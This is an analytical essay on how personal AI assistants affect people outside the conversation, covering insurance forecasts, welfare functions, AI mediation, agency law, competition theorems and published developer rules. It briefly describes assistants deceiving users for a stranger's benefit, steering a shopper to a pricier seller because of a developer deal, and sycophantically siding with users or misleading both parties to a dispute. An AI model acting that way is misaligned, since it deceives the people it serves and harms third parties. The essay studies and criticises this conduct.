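If only Ann's assistant can predict the flood and Ben doesn't suspect it, she agrees to share losses when she is the one in danger and refuses when he is, so she gains at his expense. If he realises that she knows, he can infer from her willingness to share that he is safe, so he refuses. They then lose the insurance, and both are worse off than if neither had been able to ask an assistant.

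This harm from accurate forecasts is real but often small. It disappears if people have signed a binding agreement before the forecast arrives. A warning can also help its recipient reduce the loss. If the person in danger could use it to save just over 6 of the 64 at risk, both Ann and Ben would be better off on average with a public forecast than with insurance and no forecast. The harm is therefore most worrying when people learn about a risk before they buy insurance and can do little to reduce it, as with some incurable diseases.

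Accuracy also doesn't prevent several of the externalities described earlier. A mother may skip her son's vaccine because her assistant truthfully tells her that he is unlikely to fall ill. People who all rely on one fairly accurate assistant still make the same mistakes. Good personal advice can also reduce shared knowledge, which is why Acemoglu and colleagues considered making such advice less precise.

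### Counting other people's welfare directly

An assistant could instead choose what to tell the owner by adding her supplier's welfare to hers. Economists call a formula for combining people's welfare a social welfare function. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight, while a Rawlsian one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the welfare of the worst-off person. The two can lead to opposite answers when a rich customer is in a dispute with a poor supplier.

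Korinek and Balwit doubt that a developer could find the right formula for society as a whole. Condorcet noticed that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, leaving no best choice. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining individual rankings avoids such problems in general, unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking, which leaves choices unranked where people genuinely disagree. Their practical definition is that an AI system is socially aligned if it never makes a choice that society generally agrees is worse than another.

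This standard permits a good deal of harm. A company that improves its product takes customers from its rivals, and society allows this as long as the company obeys the rules. Korinek and Balwit accept that such a company's AI can be socially aligned while imposing large losses on competitors. By the same reasoning, an assistant may tell a buyer that she has been overpaying, even though her supplier is worse off as a result, but it may not help her invent a complaint against him. People disagree about how hard it may help her bargain.

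Estimating the harm is difficult even when the assistant knows how much weight to give it. In the last row of the first table, the assistant counts both people equally but believes the user's bias does twice as much harm as it does, and the pair end up exactly as badly off as if the assistant had ignored the third party. This is a serious problem for an assistant that knows the supplier only from his angry customer's account.

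In that row, the assistant also deceives the user by giving her a negative bias, so she thinks her case is weaker than it is. Few people would want an assistant that lied to them for a stranger's benefit, and once they knew it might, they would stop believing it even when it was right. It is much safer for the assistant to let concern for others guide which truths it brings up. For instance, it could tell the worried mother about other people's babies as well as her son's low risk, and let her decide how much those babies matter to her.

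### One assistant for both sides

If the owner and the supplier used the same assistant, it could use both of their accounts. In the settlement example, two overconfident people wasted a combined $20,000 by going to trial. A mediator that convinced both of them that the claim had an even chance of succeeding would have saved them all of that money.

The best-known experiment on AI mediation is reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In the study, which involved more than 5,700 people, small groups in the UK wrote down their opinions on public questions. A system called the Habermas Machine drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, then revised them in response to criticism. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups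 were less divided afterward. Huq and colleagues' later experiment with chat rooms also suggests that it helps if an assistant considers everyone present.

A mediator does nothing for people outside the conversation. Two firms that use one to end a price war may both be pleased while their customers pay more. Mediation also can't easily include everyone affected by a vote or an infection, and the group it does include can agree on something false.

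People also have to be willing to use an impartial assistant. A claimant who is sure she will win has little reason to submit her case to one, though such claimants need it most. She may also hide the weaknesses in her case from a mediator that is talking to her opponent, although she would have admitted them to her own assistant.

### The case for loyalty

That reluctance points to a strong argument for personal loyalty. People tell assistants about debts, illnesses and affairs partly because they expect help rather than judgment. If the owner thought her assistant might act for the supplier, she would tell it less and get worse advice. The supplier could lose as well, because the assistant can't talk her out of withholding his money if she never tells it her plan.

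Another reason for restraint is that the assistant cannot check the other person's side. A woman who describes her partner's threats may need someone to believe her, and an assistant that keeps asking how he sees things could keep her in danger. Second-guessing every user who wants to end a friendship or refuse a favour would also be paternalistic, since adults are normally entitled to make such decisions, even for selfish reasons.

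The law gives some people the job of taking one side. A defence lawyer argues for her client and leaves the prosecutor to argue against him. But a court has safeguards that a private chat lacks. The other side usually has a representative, both sides can challenge the evidence, and somebody neutral decides. When a business owner asks her assistant whether her supplier is cheating her, nobody represents the supplier, and the owner decides the matter even though she is a party to it.

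Good lawyers argue a client's case in public and tell her its weaknesses in private. An assistant can likewise write a firm letter to the supplier while telling the owner that the supplier has a point about the second clause. It can be loyal in how it acts for someone and still be completely candid in what it tells her. Since most of the harm discussed so far comes from what users are led to believe, this candour removes much of the apparent conflict between loyalty and concern for others.

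### What agency law expects of an agent

Agency law, which governs people who act for someone else (the principal), imposes a strict duty of loyalty. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) lists what the duty forbids: an agent may not profit from deals made for the principal, support the other side in those deals, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or secrets for anyone else. A human agent who quietly bargained less hard with a supplier out of sympathy would probably be breaking these rules.

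But agents must follow only lawful instructions, and Kolt cites a leading English textbook according to which they must be honest with outsiders as well as with the principal. They must also make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts she would want to know or that bear on their duties to her. An agent handling her dispute could hardly leave out the two clauses that favour the supplier. By this standard, a sycophantic assistant is failing in its duty to inform its user rather than being too loyal to her.

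The interests of outsiders are central to agency law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that this law always considers three parties: the principal, the agent and the third party. If an agent has authority to act and says whom he represents, any contract is between the principal and the third party. If he conceals the principal's identity or existence, he becomes responsible for the contract too. This gives him a reason to reveal what the third party needs to know to judge the deal.

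Principals also benefit from these protections. Desai and Riedl argue that if principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones, third parties could never rely on agents, and there would be little point in having one. Personal assistants that always took their users' side would lose other people's trust in the same way.

These rules mostly apply when an agent deals with an outsider. An assistant that advises the owner in private never contacts the supplier, so it has no chance to deceive him. Her beliefs harm him when she acts on them. Agency law helps him only indirectly, through the agent's duty to keep her properly informed.

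Software also isn't an agent in the legal sense, because it can't consent to the relationship and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter it. Desai and Riedl therefore treat agency law as a list of problems that engineers should solve by other means. Software has one advantage over people, which is that its designers can build in disclosure. For example, they could make an assistant always identify the person it represents.

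In their earlier paper *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai observe that developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. They propose including loyalty and disclosure in the definitions of honesty and harmlessness. They worry mainly about disloyalty to the user. In their example, a shopper wants an item for less than $500. Her assistant finds it at $425 and at $450, and chooses the more expensive one because the company behind the assistant has a deal with that seller. In Gabriel and colleagues' terms, the assistant favours the developer over the user.

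Kolt thinks that loyalty to the user is too narrow a goal. He argues that aligning an AI agent with one person ignores the harm to everyone else and could embolden malicious people. He thinks developers should aim for agents that serve a wider range of interests. The law offers some precedents. Trustees may have to treat several beneficiaries impartially, and some human agents work for several principals at once. One way to handle conflicts between principals is to get everyone's consent, but Kolt admits that this would be impractical with millions of people. He leaves open whose interests an AI agent should serve.

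Desai and Riedl object that training for harmlessness already makes models balance competing aims. They add that attempts to serve all "stakeholders" tend to end in paralysis unless somebody says whose interests come first. They are right that Kolt's proposal needs an order of priority, but their confidence in existing training seems misplaced on matters of belief. Although that training may well stop a model from helping with a bomb threat, it did not stop the eleven models in the *Science* study from siding with about half of the people whom forum readers had blamed for a quarrel.

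### When assistants compete for users

Perhaps developers don't need to agree on any of this, because users can switch to a better assistant. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition can serve a user very well even if every assistant on the market has an agenda.

Their user, Alice, has to choose an action a without knowing the state of the world y. Her utility is u(a, y), and assistant i's provider has a utility Uᵢ(a, y) of its own. None of the Uᵢ needs to resemble u. It is enough that some weighted average of them does:

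|Σ wᵢ·Uᵢ(a, y) + m − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y

where the weights wᵢ are not negative and add up to one, m is a constant, and ε is the largest remaining gap. Suppose that Alice is a doctor, and that each drug company offers an assistant that wants good treatment for patients but also wants her to prescribe the company's own products. Every prescription that one company wins is one that the others lose, so the biases cancel out in the average and what remains is good treatment.

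The theorem compares Alice's utility with U*, the most that she could get from a single assistant that shared her goals exactly. Once no provider can gain by changing its assistant, her expected utility is at least

U* − 2ε

In the proof, any provider could switch to the assistant that is ideal for Alice, which would give her at least U*. If the market has settled, no provider gains from that switch, so the weighted average of the providers' utilities doesn't rise. Apart from the constant, that average is always within ε of Alice's own utility, so the switch can't raise her utility by more than 2ε. She must therefore already have been within 2ε of U*.

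This version assumes that Alice would act the same way whichever provider made the switch, which is true if the ideal assistant lets her work out her best action. In another version, she tries all the assistants and then uses only the best one, and the guarantee holds without that assumption. In small simulations with up to six providers, going from one provider to two usually helped her significantly.

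*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to many users with different goals, and shows that personalisation can help. Suppose there are two providers and two users. Each provider wants a different user to be well informed, but cares more about keeping the other user uninformed. If both users must get the same answers, the providers may tell them nothing useful. If each user can get her own answers, each provider has a reason to inform the user it favours, so both users learn the truth.

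The second paper also tests whether real models are varied enough for the mathematics to apply. It treats US demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Weighted combinations of the models' survey answers came close to the groups' own answers, though some groups were harder to match. This is encouraging evidence of variety, but survey answers don't show what companies want their users to do.

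### Why the guarantees leave out everyone else

Alice's utility depends on her own action and the state of the world. In the second paper, too, each user's utility depends only on what she does, not on what other users do. The theorems therefore assume no belief externalities between users, and their guarantees don't cover people who don't use an assistant.

In another made-up example, a firm owner gains 10 by withholding payment if her supplier can't afford to sue, and loses 20 if he can. The two cases are equally likely. Without advice, she pays in full, because withholding would lose her 5 on average. An ideal assistant tells her whether the supplier can afford to sue. She then withholds payment only when he can't, and gains 5 on average. If the supplier loses 15 each time she withholds payment, he loses 7.5 on average.

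| | Owner | Supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal assistant for the owner | +5 | −7.5 | −2.5 |

Competition would guarantee the owner her 5, but it would leave the two of them worse off in total than if she had never asked, even though nobody told her anything false.

In the second paper, existing users keep their guarantee when someone with completely different aims starts using the assistants, as long as answers are personalised. This follows from the assumption that each existing user's utility doesn't depend on what the newcomer does. The assumption is reasonable if the newcomer wants recipes, but not if he is using the assistant to sue an existing user.

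The theorems imply that competition helps other people to the extent that the user already cares about them. Alice the doctor, for example, wants the best treatment for her patients, so competition that serves her also serves them.

However, it can also remove the developer's concern for others. If one developer's utility is identical to the owner's, the condition holds exactly, with all the weight on that developer. The owner then gets everything a perfectly loyal assistant could give her, even if every other developer wants to protect her supplier. (This is the author's inference from the first theorem.) A developer that counts third parties' welfare can't do much for them if users are free to leave for one that doesn't.

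That conclusion supports Korinek and Balwit's view that social alignment will generally need outside intervention. They discuss bans for the worst uses, taxes for activities that are harmful only in excess, and assessments of a system's effects on society, modelled on the environmental studies done before building an airport. Taxing a belief externality would be very hard, because nobody can measure the harm done by a chat the way they can measure a chimney's emissions. Rules about conduct, such as a duty not to leave out important facts, look more practical.

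Korinek and Balwit would apply some rules to AI systems themselves as well as to the people who run them. Such rules would restrain operators who ignore social norms and guide well-meaning ones who lack experience. They may also be easier to enforce. Korinek and Balwit point out that an algorithm that makes loan decisions is easier to test for bias than individual loan officers were.

Real competition may also serve users less well than the theorems suggest. The theorems assume that Alice knows how every assistant behaves, uses each one as well as possible and draws the right conclusions from what it tells her. Collina and colleagues call their first paper's analysis highly stylised. Actual users tend to prefer an assistant that affirms them to a neutral one, even when they don't find its advice more useful.

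### What developers have written down

The two best-known sets of published rules draw on several of these approaches. In the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the rules on outsiders are close to those of agency law. Claude acts for its principals but should still care about the well-being of other people in a conversation. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. It should also weigh possible harm to third parties when deciding whether to help with something.

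OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, protects outsiders mainly by limiting what the assistant will help with, for example through rules on privacy and dangerous information. Users have a lot of freedom within those limits. Neither document instructs the assistant to add up everyone's welfare and choose beliefs on that basis.

The constitution and the Model Spec are more alike on honesty. The constitution rules out even white lies, as well as false impressions created by selective emphasis or technically true statements. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should by default not mislead the user, either by saying false things or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change her understanding. Both would therefore cover the missing clauses in the owner's contract. Claude may still choose what to emphasise out of kindness, so what the constitution permits depends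 a good deal on when such emphasis becomes misleading.

Both companies also tell their models not to be sycophantic. OpenAI wants the assistant to keep its factual answers the same however a question is phrased. Anthropic adds that Claude should not encourage people to rely on it more than they would want to on reflection. OpenAI forbids the assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own, while Anthropic wants Claude to encourage people to think for themselves, partly because it talks to so many of them. That reason concerns society as a whole, and it is the closest either company comes to addressing the problem of many people sharing one assistant's mistakes.

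Models don't fully follow these rules. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the models that became more sycophantic when given memory profiles had come out before Anthropic's constitution. But the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna still sometimes gave in to patients who insisted on a mistaken diagnosis.

Such tests measure whether an assistant gives in to its user, so the effect on anyone else has to be inferred. A developer could test that effect more directly by describing the same dispute to an assistant twice, once as the firm owner and once as the supplier, with the same contract attached. If the assistant leads both sides to expect to win, it has misled at least one of them.
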